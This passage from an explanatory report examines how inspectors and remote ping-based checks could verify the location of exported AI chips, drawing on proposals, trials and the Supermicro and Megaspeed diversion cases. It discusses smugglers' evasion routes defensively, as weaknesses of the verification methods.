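The complaint about paperwork is stronger, because a seller now has to examine companies it has no contract with. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the low threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity they rent to covered companies from the rest. Separating it may also help inspectors, who could count a fixed set of racks instead of reconstructing a total from every customer's invoices.

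## On-site counts and inspections

Someone hiding chips may have written the sales records, repair logs and contracts. The most direct way to check these documents is to visit the site and look for the chips. Inspectors need to know beforehand how many chips are recorded for the site, because a count alone can't reveal that any are missing.

### Steps of an inspection

Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors test a country's declaration by looking for a random sample of the declared chips. The practical details below are inferences, mostly from the weaknesses of repair logs and labels. At the hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 nodes, an inspection could go like this:

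1. The operator hands over a list of every chip that should be on site, with its serial number, node and slot, and a separate list of chips that are away for repair. From then on it can't change either list.
2. The inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the list of chips on site. They draw them after receiving the list, so the operator can't prepare those chips in advance.
3. Technicians open the nodes that hold the chosen chips, and the inspectors read the number on each chip or board.
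4. The inspectors compare each reading with the list. An empty slot, an unexpected serial number or a chip of another model counts as a gap.
5. For each gap, the operator has a fixed time to produce the chip or a record of where it went. The inspectors then check the record with whoever is supposed to have the chip.

To detect missing chips, inspectors have to draw their sample from the operator's list of declared chips, because a sample taken by walking through the hall would never include a missing one. Sampling slots in the hall does help to find chips that the operator never declared, so a careful team would do some of both.

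Opening nodes is expensive for the operator. A random sample of about 300 chips is spread across almost 300 nodes, and if one large job is running on the whole site, taking any of those nodes offline interrupts the job. The operator could save the model and pause the job, or swap in standby nodes a few at a time. It could also have each node report its serial numbers electronically, which costs almost nothing, but the inspectors would have to rely on software that the operator controls.

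### How many chips to check

The sampling formula for a worldwide registry also works for a single site. With f as the missing fraction and p as the chance of finding at least one gap, the number of checks is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

If 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors need 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1. If 0.1% are missing, they need 2,995. For a 95% target, dividing three by the missing fraction gives a good estimate.

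The formula assumes that the same chip can be drawn twice. Inspectors wouldn't check a chip again, which saves some work when the sample is large. In the earlier example, the site has 740 chips away for repair. The last column of the table shows how many of these the same sample would include by chance if the operator had left them on the list.

| Chips missing from 100,000 | Checks by the formula | Checks without repeats | Chips away for repair in the sample |
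|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 59 | 59 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 299 | 298 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2,995 | 2,950 | 22 |
| 40 | 7,488 | about 7,200 | 53 |
| 8 (one node) | about 37,400 | about 31,200 | 231 |

Inspectors can find a large theft with little work, but they would have to check nearly a third of the site to find one missing node. If two inspectors need ten minutes per chip, the 299 checks for a large theft take them about 50 hours, and the 2,950 checks for a missing node take almost 500.

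Inspectors could save time by reading all eight chips in every node they open, though how much depends on how the chips went missing. If someone took one chip from each of 1,000 nodes, 8% of the nodes are missing a chip, and opening 36 random nodes is enough. If someone took 125 complete nodes, only 1% of the nodes are affected, and inspectors still need to open about 300.

If 1% or more of the chips were missing, the inspectors would have had at most a 5% chance of drawing a clean sample. A clean sample does not mean there is a 95% chance that nothing is missing. With 500 chips missing, 299 checks would still find no gap about 22% of the time.

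The calculation also depends on assumptions that a cheating operator would try to break. The list must include every chip the site has received, or the missing ones may never be in the draw. The operator must be unable to predict the choice or fetch a chip after hearing its number. The inspectors must also recognise fakes. If fakes fooled them half the time, they would need 598 checks instead of 299, and if fakes always fooled them, no number of checks would help.

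Spreading a theft over many sites makes it harder to detect at any one of them. Suppose a country takes 5,000 chips, enough for a small covert site, evenly from 20 sites of 100,000. Each site loses 250 chips, or 0.25%, and inspectors would need almost 1,200 checks per site to be 95% sure of finding a missing chip at each. But if they only want to know whether the country is cheating anywhere, 1,200 checks in total, or about 60 per site, are enough, provided they draw them from one combined list of all the sites' chips.

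### False alarms from repairs

If 740 of 100,000 chips were away, an inspector who checked a sample of 299 and treated any absent chip as suspicious would raise a false alarm about an honest operator 89% of the time. With a sample of 2,995, a false alarm would be practically certain.

Allowing for a normal number of absences doesn't solve this very well. A sample of 299 chips from an honest operator would contain about 2.2 absent chips on average, so inspectors might raise the alarm only at five or more. They would then accuse an honest operator about 7% of the time. But they would catch an operator missing another 1,000 chips only about 60% of the time, because the average would rise to just 5.2.

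It works better to take chips with an open repair record off the list before drawing the sample and check them separately, by asking the maker or repair centre for the serial number. The remaining false alarms come from late or faulty records. If the operator has failed to record one in 20 of the 740 removals, 37 chips will look as if someone has taken them. A sample of 299 includes at least one of these about 10% of the time, and a sample of 2,995 does about two-thirds of the time.

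Replacing chips causes another kind of discrepancy, where the slot is full but the serial number doesn't match the site's list. If the site replaces 9,000 chips a year and its list is 30 days old, about 740 entries will be out of date. The list therefore has to be current on the day of the visit.

### Seals, cameras and exits between visits

Even a perfect inspection only shows what is at a site that day. A covert site with 5,000 H100s, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would take about 58 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If inspectors came every six months on known dates, someone could move the chips to the covert site after one visit, train a model there and return them before the next.

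Scher and Thiergart therefore propose continuous monitoring where visits are too infrequent to catch this. Inspectors, or preferably a joint team that includes the inspected country, would watch the chips with cameras and control what enters and leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart expect existing fences and cameras to be good enough as long as both sides can monitor them. Their precedent for monitoring the exits is the START nuclear arms treaty, which provided for continuous monitoring as well as inspections.

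A tamper-evident seal is a tag or coating that nobody can remove and replace without leaving marks. Seals suit stores of spare chips and racks that are out of use, since nobody should need to open either. Sealing every working node would be much less practical. If technicians opened a node for each of the site's estimated 81 failures a day, they would break almost 30,000 seals a year. Inspectors would have to replace these seals and decide whether each break was innocent. Scher and Thiergart note that seals help detect tampering but don't prevent it.

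Cameras could show who opened a node and what they took out or put in. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably install their own. That would be safer, since an operator could edit or redirect footage from existing cameras. The cameras should point at the chips, which also limits what else they reveal about the site.

Monitored exits would be especially useful against false repair claims. About 25 chips leave the site for repair each day, and a similar number arrive, so staff at the exit could read every serial number and match it to an open repair record. If technicians sent whole eight-chip boards instead, up to 200 chips might leave in a day, which is still manageable. Staff would also have to open or scan other freight, because someone could otherwise take chips out in a box marked as cables.

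In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart published these estimates of feasibility and preparation time:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Less than one year |
| Inspectors verify the identity and number of chips | High | Less than one year |
| Jointly monitored perimeter and exits | High | Less than two years |

Scher and Thiergart call the estimates rough, and the ratings assume that governments want the scheme to work. They see access as the scheme's main difficulty, since a country would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings.

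One proposal to make inspections easier is to move AI chips into a small number of data centres, where companies could still own them and use them remotely. Inspectors need about 300 checks to find a 1% loss at one site of 100,000 chips. If the same chips are split evenly across 20 sites, finding a 1% loss at each site takes about 290 checks per site, or 5,800 in total. Inspectors would also have 20 sets of exits to watch. However, concentrating chips creates larger targets for theft or attack.

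### Notice

Unannounced visits at random times could replace some of this monitoring. With an average of two visits a year, inspectors would have a 27% chance of arriving during the 58 days the chips were away. An average of one visit a month would raise the chance to 85%, and reaching 95% would take about 19 visits a year. Each visit could be short, because with 5,000 chips missing the inspectors would need only 59 checks, or about ten hours' work for two people. For losses of this size, many small visits at random times are better than one thorough visit on a date the operator knows.

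Choosing inspection dates at random doesn't help much if inspectors give two weeks' notice. In that time, a cheating operator could bring back the missing chips, borrow others from a second site or prepare fakes. Inspectors can prevent borrowing by visiting both sites on the same day. Checking serial numbers also prevents it, unless the operator has copied the labels.

Honest operators have good reason to want some notice of an inspection, since they need to save running jobs, arrange escorts and put away confidential material. A few hours is probably enough time for this but too little to ship in thousands of chips from another country. Inspectors could announce the site on the morning of the visit and wait until they are inside to draw the sample of serial numbers to check.

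The US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some safeguard against diversion. Congressional leaders had approved it for inclusion in the annual defence bill by early December 2026, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version passed by a House committee in March lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several possible safeguards. This wording doesn't require surprise visits, and Rehman argues that firms could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrived. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objection follows from the quoted text. The Commerce Department could still choose random visits, or it could choose another safeguard and hold no visits.

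### US end-use checks and the dummy servers

The US already inspects some exported goods. In an end-use check, BIS officials visit a buyer after the sale to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be and whether the buyer is using them as promised. It is unclear how many of these checks BIS could make at data centres in a year.

Counting the chips wouldn't need a large staff. If all of the roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts held AI chips and each received one visit a year with 299 checks, a team of two would need about 25,000 hours to do them all. At 1,800 working hours a year, 14 teams could do the checks, but travel and tracing gaps would take additional time. Getting permission to enter and finding out which chips should be there are likely to be bigger obstacles than staffing.

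Sellers also inspect their customers. They have the best list of the serial numbers they shipped, but they lose business if a large customer fails an inspection.

A US criminal case suggests how both kinds of inspection can go wrong. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to a US server maker, which most observers believe is Supermicro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations. The real servers had gone to China, and the defendants allegedly filled a customer's rented warehouse in Southeast Asia with thousands of non-working replicas, some with false labels and serial numbers. They allegedly did this for the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025, then reused some of the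 replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, which the indictment places in December.

These are still largely allegations. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. They included conspiracies to defraud the US and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express. His plea supports the claim of a conspiracy, but the published details about dummy servers come from the indictment. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Supermicro is not a defendant.

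If the allegations are true, drawing a larger sample wouldn't have helped an inspector who only read labels, but switching on a single replica would have exposed it as fake, because the replicas didn't work. Inspectors could power up a few randomly chosen servers and run a calculation that only the right kind of chip can finish in the expected time. So many expensive servers sitting in boxes in a warehouse should also have seemed odd, although an honest customer might have been waiting for its data centre to open.

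According to the Justice Department, Sun and a broker who worked with the defendants prepared the replicas before the government inspection, and surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. An inspector might have learned more from the warehouse's recordings of the previous week than from the labels.

### Megaspeed

Nvidia and the US government both inspected the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, but more than a year later there was still no public agreement about whether any chips had gone to China.

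Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises an October 2025 New York Times investigation of Megaspeed. According to the newspaper, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, and committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips in a year. The newspaper also reported allegations that Megaspeed had sent chips on to China or let Chinese companies use them remotely.

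The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS officials and Singapore police made an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

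Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later testified that Nvidia's general counsel had stopped the sales after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments. *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (WKYU, 2026) reports that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some chips at its data centres. In both accounts, Megaspeed influenced which chips Nvidia could inspect, so the sample wasn't random.

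Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang nevertheless told Bloomberg in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" of chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Senator Elizabeth Warren later said he had also claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. She called that a lie, because the chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

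Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling includes 50,000 chips that Megaspeed imported, according to import records, but that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed certainly imported far fewer than a million chips, so the missing chips would be more than 5% of its stock, and 59 random checks against a full list would probably have revealed the gap. The problem was therefore probably not the number of chips Nvidia checked.

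An incomplete list of Megaspeed's chips could explain the difference. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's "affiliates" from media reports. If affiliates or resellers bought some of the chips, Nvidia might have found every chip it had on record for Megaspeed but missed thousands that were in the import records. The chips could also have been at sites Nvidia didn't visit.

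Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections and reviews by the US, Malaysia and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. It republished the statement on 9 November 2026 and three days later announced that a US law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Megaspeed hasn't disclosed how many GPUs it owns or what BIS examined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

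Malaysia was meanwhile investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had re-exported hardware it had imported for local data centres. After several months officials still couldn't say, although the prime minister said there was no evidence any had left the country. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist later in November, so the company now needs approval for US exports and will probably not get it. Blacklisting isn't a criminal conviction, and the authorities had not announced any charges against the company as of their joint statement on 16 November.

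On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted the chips. According to The Korea Times, he said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed or its affiliates but was still investigating. He blamed a complicated supply chain in which the chips end up with "our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any.

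When asked about his earlier assurances, Jensen Huang told Warren that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. That may be true, but Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list five months before the Bloomberg interview, at least partly because it couldn't complete its inspections. Huang said he learned of the listing only "sometime later" and couldn't remember when.

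Megaspeed's census could answer some of the remaining questions if the law firm compares serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records and the import records for every affiliate. The firm would also need to draw the sample itself and test that the chips work. If it only counts the GPUs that Megaspeed shows it, it will learn how many chips Megaspeed has now, but not how many have left.

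## Measuring a chip's location remotely

Inspectors need permission to enter a building, and they can't see what happens to its chips between visits. A server in another city can check on a chip every day, as long as the chip is switched on and connected to the internet. The server sends a short test message, called a "ping", and times the reply to work out the farthest away the chip could be. This method is called ping-based location verification.

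El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares locating chips remotely to Apple's Find My service for lost phones and headphones. But a ping usually narrows a chip's location only to an area hundreds of kilometres across, which is much less precise than Find My, which can often lead someone to the right building. The ping may still be enough to show that a chip isn't in China.

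### How a reply limits the distance

The 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, made the case for this method. IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A later, unsigned proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the report and sets out a procedure. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known address (a "landmark") sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
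2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. It repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion on the network only ever slows a message down.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the system combines their results.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to reach the chip and come back, so

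greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time / 2

A round trip of 10 ms means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark, and each additional millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. The limit holds regardless of how long the chip takes to sign or how indirect the cable route is, because these delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

If there are several landmarks, the chip must be inside all of their circles. Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and landmarks in three other cities time its replies. The times in this example are invented, and real routes are often slower.

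| Landmark | Distance to Kuala Lumpur | Round trip | Chip is within | Fastest possible round trip from Shenzhen, by fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 310 km | 5 ms | 500 km | 26 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,190 km | 13 ms | 1,300 km | 17 ms |
| Jakarta | 1,190 km | 13 ms | 1,300 km | 33 ms |

The Singapore reading alone rules out China, and the Bangkok reading rules out Singapore, which is about 1,430 km from Bangkok. The remaining area covers the middle of the Malay Peninsula, some sea and a small part of Sumatra.

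If the owner delayed each reply by 20 ms, the radius of the Singapore circle would grow from 500 to 2,500 km and the circle would reach southern China. The chip would still be inside it, but the measurement would no longer show that the chip was in a permitted country. Delay therefore makes a chip in Malaysia look suspicious, but it can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be within 500 km of Singapore, because that chip would have to reply 21 ms sooner than a signal in fibre could make the round trip.

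The reply must contain the random number, so a chip can't send it before the question arrives. Without this requirement, a distant machine could reply early and appear close, as Kohls and Diaz (2021) explain in *VerLoc*, which describes a system for checking where internet servers are.

A chip can still appear closer than it is if its reply travels faster than light does in fibre, for example by radio or laser. IAPS considers using the speed of light in a vacuum instead, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. But informal experiments with real ping times suggested that this stricter rule would often fail to verify chips whose owners had reported their locations truthfully, perhaps more than half the time.

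In one of the report's own examples, the assumed signal speed affects whether China can be ruled out. A data centre in Tokyo exchanged pings with Osaka in an average of 4.665 ms each way. At the speed of light in fibre, that puts the data centre within 933 km of Osaka, which makes China implausible. At vacuum speed the limit is 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. The Malaysian example has more room for error, since the Singapore circle grows only to 750 km even at vacuum speed.

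A slow reply places a chip only within a large area. For a data centre in Shanghai, the one-way time to Osaka was 24.24 ms, which means the chip could be up to 4,848 km from Osaka. A circle of that radius covers most of East Asia, so an official could conclude only that the chip might be in China and needs a closer look.

### What the signature proves

The timing measures the distance to whatever answered, so the landmark also checks the signature for evidence that the right chip answered. During manufacture, the chipmaker gives each chip its own secret key and issues a certificate, a signed statement that links the chip's identity to a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only a holder of the secret key can make one.

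Nvidia already uses such keys for attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware and configuration. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that attestation doesn't show where the machine is. Ping-based verification adds location information by timing the chip's signed reply.

Most accelerators can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's main processor handles the messages. The landmark must therefore verify that the accelerator, and not the main processor, produced the signature. If a main processor in Kuala Lumpur relayed each request to an accelerator in Shenzhen, the detour would add at least 25 ms. But if the main processor had a copy of the accelerator's key, it could sign the reply itself and avoid that delay.

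The method depends on keeping that key secret. Someone who extracted it could leave a small computer answering pings in Malaysia and ship the chip to China, and the landmarks' measurements would still place the chip in Malaysia. A smuggler would have physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features, which hold the keys, to withstand advanced attacks by someone with such access.

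Each chip has its own key, so a thief who extracts one key can hide only that chip. To equip a covert site, the thief would have to repeat the extraction thousands of times and risk damaging expensive hardware. A flaw that exposed keys through software, or a leak of the chipmaker's certificate-signing keys, would be far more serious because it could affect every chip of the same model.

### Recognising a chip by its hardware

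Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences, so there would be no key to steal. In their test program, the processing units on a GPU race each other to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they succeed differs between GPUs of the same model and serves as a fingerprint. The verifier also sends a number, called a seed, that changes how the race runs. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so an owner can't replay an earlier answer.

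They rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the record and the other two as the test. The closest match in the records came from the right GPU in 98.8% of cases. Using the better match of two test runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

This is a good result for a first experiment, but 24 chips is a very small sample compared with the millions in use. Tee and Happel still need to find out whether fingerprints stay the same after a chip is shipped, restarted or run at a different temperature. They also haven't ruled out that someone could imitate a chip with software.

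The fingerprinting program's speed is a harder problem for location checks. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark has to time the fingerprint and the signal together. If the owner could make the program run 1% faster, for example by overclocking the chip, the 29 ms saved would hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise this weakness, and they did not measure the location of any chip. A verifier could take the fingerprint separately from a fast ping, but then someone with a stolen key could answer the ping.

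Registration would also take time. A verifier that checked a chip daily for five years would need about 1,800 seeds, since it can use each seed only once. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, the factory would have to run the program on every chip for about 12 hours. Weekly checks would cut this to under two hours. For now, fingerprints look more useful as an occasional test of whether a key is still in the right chip.

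### Why satellite positioning suits data centres badly

GPS can locate a receiver to within a few metres, but its signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and an accelerator sits in a metal rack inside a building full of electrical interference. The data centre would need an outdoor antenna, and GPS would then locate the antenna rather than the chip, which could be somewhere else, connected by a long cable.

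GPS also relies on the device to report its own position. Ordinary GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites researchers who did this with equipment costing about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Methods based on nearby mobile masts or wifi networks have a similar weakness.

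Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast signals that a receiver can authenticate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which names no author, suggests using these signals as a second check at sites near a border, where pings are least informative. Authentication makes a signal harder to forge, but IAPS warns that someone may still be able to record a real signal, even an encrypted one, and replay it elsewhere.

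### What the accuracy trials measured

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from ordinary internet servers. Kohls and Diaz simulated 1,000 servers across 15 European countries, using delays based on real measurements. They also tested VerLoc on about 3,460 machines in Nym, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Each pair of machines exchanged 200 pings and kept the fastest.

The unsigned proposal also cites a 2024 US test by Sheng and colleagues. The table includes this test and the best-known demonstration on AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions that demonstration but doesn't give its location error or the number of sites.

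| Trial | What it located | Landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerLoc simulation | 1,000 simulated servers in Europe | At least 80 for most servers | Median error 103 km; right country in 92% of cases |
| VerLoc on Nym | Ordinary servers | 40 or 80 per server | Median error 60 km |
| Sheng and colleagues | Internet hosts in the US | 450 | Precision similar to VerLoc's |
| H100 demonstration | Nvidia H100s | Servers on Google's cloud | Reported as successful |

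The H100 demonstration suggests that existing chips can take part in location checks and that landmarks can run on rented servers, but it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly cast doubt on an honest data centre.

The median error was 60 km, so the estimates for half of the servers were off by more than that. The estimates also put 8% of simulated servers in the wrong country, which would be a high error rate for an enforcement agency. Chips in one building share much the same route to the internet, so an error would tend to affect a whole site. At a rate of 8%, 40 out of 500 large data centres would appear to be in the wrong country.

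But the simulation was harder than most export-control cases. It had to tell neighbours such as Belgium and the Netherlands apart, whereas an export-control agency mainly cares whether a chip could be in a restricted country. VerLoc also picked its landmarks at random to prevent cheating, but a regulator could place its own close to large data centres. Increasing the number of landmarks on Nym from 40 to 80 made less than half a kilometre's difference, so once there are a few dozen landmarks, their location probably matters more than their number.

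Location estimates that are accurate in Europe and the US may be less accurate in other regions, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS gives the example of Seoul and Shanghai, where the average round trip took about 356 ms. That is slightly longer than the round trip between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. A distance limit based on 356 ms would be 35,600 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

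### Borders, added delay and private lines

The precision a regulator needs depends on how far away the nearest restricted territory is. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, and Vietnam is on one of the smuggling routes that C4ADS identified. To confirm that a chip in Hanoi is not in China, a landmark in the city would need to receive the chip's reply within 1.4 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign it. The Tokyo–Osaka pings took about 5 ms longer than a straight fibre would require, so the landmark would probably have to be in the same data centre as the chip or have a very direct connection to it. Gdańsk in Poland is even closer, about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

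Near such borders, a smuggler could blame a little extra delay on the network, for example when a chip that should be in Gdańsk responds slowly from Kaliningrad. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit, after which the verifier no longer accepts that the chip is somewhere permitted. This stops the smuggler from benefiting from the delay, but honest owners with slow connections would also fail the check.

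Delay can mislead a verifier more if the verifier estimates the chip's most likely position instead of the farthest it could be. A cheater can pull the estimate away from the true location by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A limit on distance is therefore safer for export controls than a best guess, though less precise.

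*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) argues that attackers can only add delay, which is true when the verifier calculates distance from the speed-of-light limit. But messages on the public internet usually travel well below the speed of light in fibre, so some verifiers calibrate their landmarks to typical speeds to get smaller circles. A chip's owner can then use a private fibre line, which is faster, to make the chip appear closer than it is. If a landmark assumed 100 km per millisecond, a chip 1,000 km away on a direct line could answer in 10 ms and appear to be within 500 km. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is affordable for anyone hiding thousands of chips.

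An attacker could also take control of landmarks and make them report false times. IAPS cites an experiment in which manipulating a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Kohls and Diaz found that an attacker needed to control more than 30% of the machines to make VerLoc accept false locations. Landmarks inside a restricted country would be the easiest to seize, so it is better to place them around the country, outside its borders.

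More landmarks near borders would raise the cost. In 2024, IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The top of that range is close to CNAS's estimate of $11 million a year for random inspections, but pings could cover every connected chip instead of a few hundred.

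Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared pings with physical inspections. According to CSET's *export controls* page, they found pings more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of inspections. The combination makes sense because a landmark would keep accepting replies made with a stolen key, while an inspector can open the server and find that the chip is missing. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also considers video tours, which are cheaper than visits but easier to stage.

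### Chips that don't answer

Pings work only while a chip is on and connected. A chip can't reply if it has failed or is in a warehouse, on a ship or behind a strict firewall. At the hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s, about 740 would be away for repair at any time, so their failure to reply wouldn't be a sign of wrongdoing.

Diverted chips would probably not respond either. A company using smuggled chips in Shenzhen has no reason to connect them to a landmark, and the chips can train a model without one. The method therefore works mainly by letting honest owners prove where their chips are, so that investigators can concentrate on the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that such proof could also reduce the paperwork owners face under export controls.

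Daily pings would have shown that all 2,400 H100s the Malaysian shell company sent on to China had stopped responding at about the same time, and someone could have asked the company why within days. But the pings couldn't have shown where the chips had gone, and the company might have stopped answering questions by then.

A verifier needs the owner's records to distinguish this from a repair. The unsigned proposal would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, and would flag a chip only if the problem continued over repeated measurements. The verifier could also compare silent chips with open repair cases. A few dozen silent chips from different servers, each with a return number from Nvidia, would be much less worrying than a whole row of racks that went silent overnight.

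The verifier would also have to decide how long a chip may stay silent. A one-week limit would flag many genuine repairs, which can easily take a month. A 60-day limit would give a covert site with 5,000 H100s enough time to reach the EU's training compute threshold. The verifier could avoid choosing one limit for every case by requiring a repair record for any silence of more than a few days.

### Security and privacy objections

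A location check requires each participating chip to communicate with outside computers. Data centres normally block unexpected traffic, so owners would have to make an exception in their firewalls. They would also have to install new software or firmware, and a mistake in either change could give an attacker a way in. Advocates reply that the chip can start the encrypted connection itself, and that the exchange needs only a random number and a signature. This makes the risk small but doesn't eliminate it, and some highly secure sites have no internet connection.

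The most prominent objection came from China in mid-2025, when its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" and said that US experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors. Transformer notes that ping-based verification needs neither.

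The worry about shutdown has some basis, however, because both IAPS and the unsigned proposal discuss slowing or disabling chips that fail a location check. This would address the problem of silent chips, since a smuggled chip that never responded would stop working properly. But a false reading, or an attacker who controlled enough landmarks, could also shut down a legitimate data centre. The unsigned proposal would use the feature only after thorough testing. A check that only reports location carries much less risk, and buyers may reasonably want to know that the chipmaker can't add the ability to slow or disable chips later.

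In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility first. Some critics say that major changes to a chip take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replies that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, and IAPS has estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. The H100 demonstration supports Petrie's view that tracking can work, but it gives little evidence of how much effort it would take to support in thousands of customers' data centres.

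The method's low precision helps protect privacy. A landmark's measurements can show that a chip is somewhere in central Malaysia without revealing the customer's data or the chip's exact address. But if 100,000 chips respond over the same connection, the results also reveal the size of the cluster and when parts of it were switched off. Competitors and foreign governments would want this information.

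The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits government surveillance but makes the evidence less independent. For example, Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. If the government relied on those results, it would depend on the seller's account of its own customers, as it did with Megaspeed. If it ran a few landmark servers of its own, it could check a sample of Nvidia's results without collecting data on every chip.

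## Location tracking in use and in law

By late 2026, location checks were moving from research papers into contracts and draft law. Nvidia had told some foreign cloud companies to install software that can report where their chips are. Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a safeguard against diversion. Neither measure applies to chips that stay in the United States.

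### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, monitors GPUs in data centres. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each node and enrols it with a code from Nvidia's website. The node then appears on an online dashboard within about five minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. The agent's documentation, published by NVIDIA (2026), lists the data it gathers:

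- each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and error codes
- how busy each GPU is
- the state of the node's main processor, memory, disks and network
- the versions of the drivers and other software

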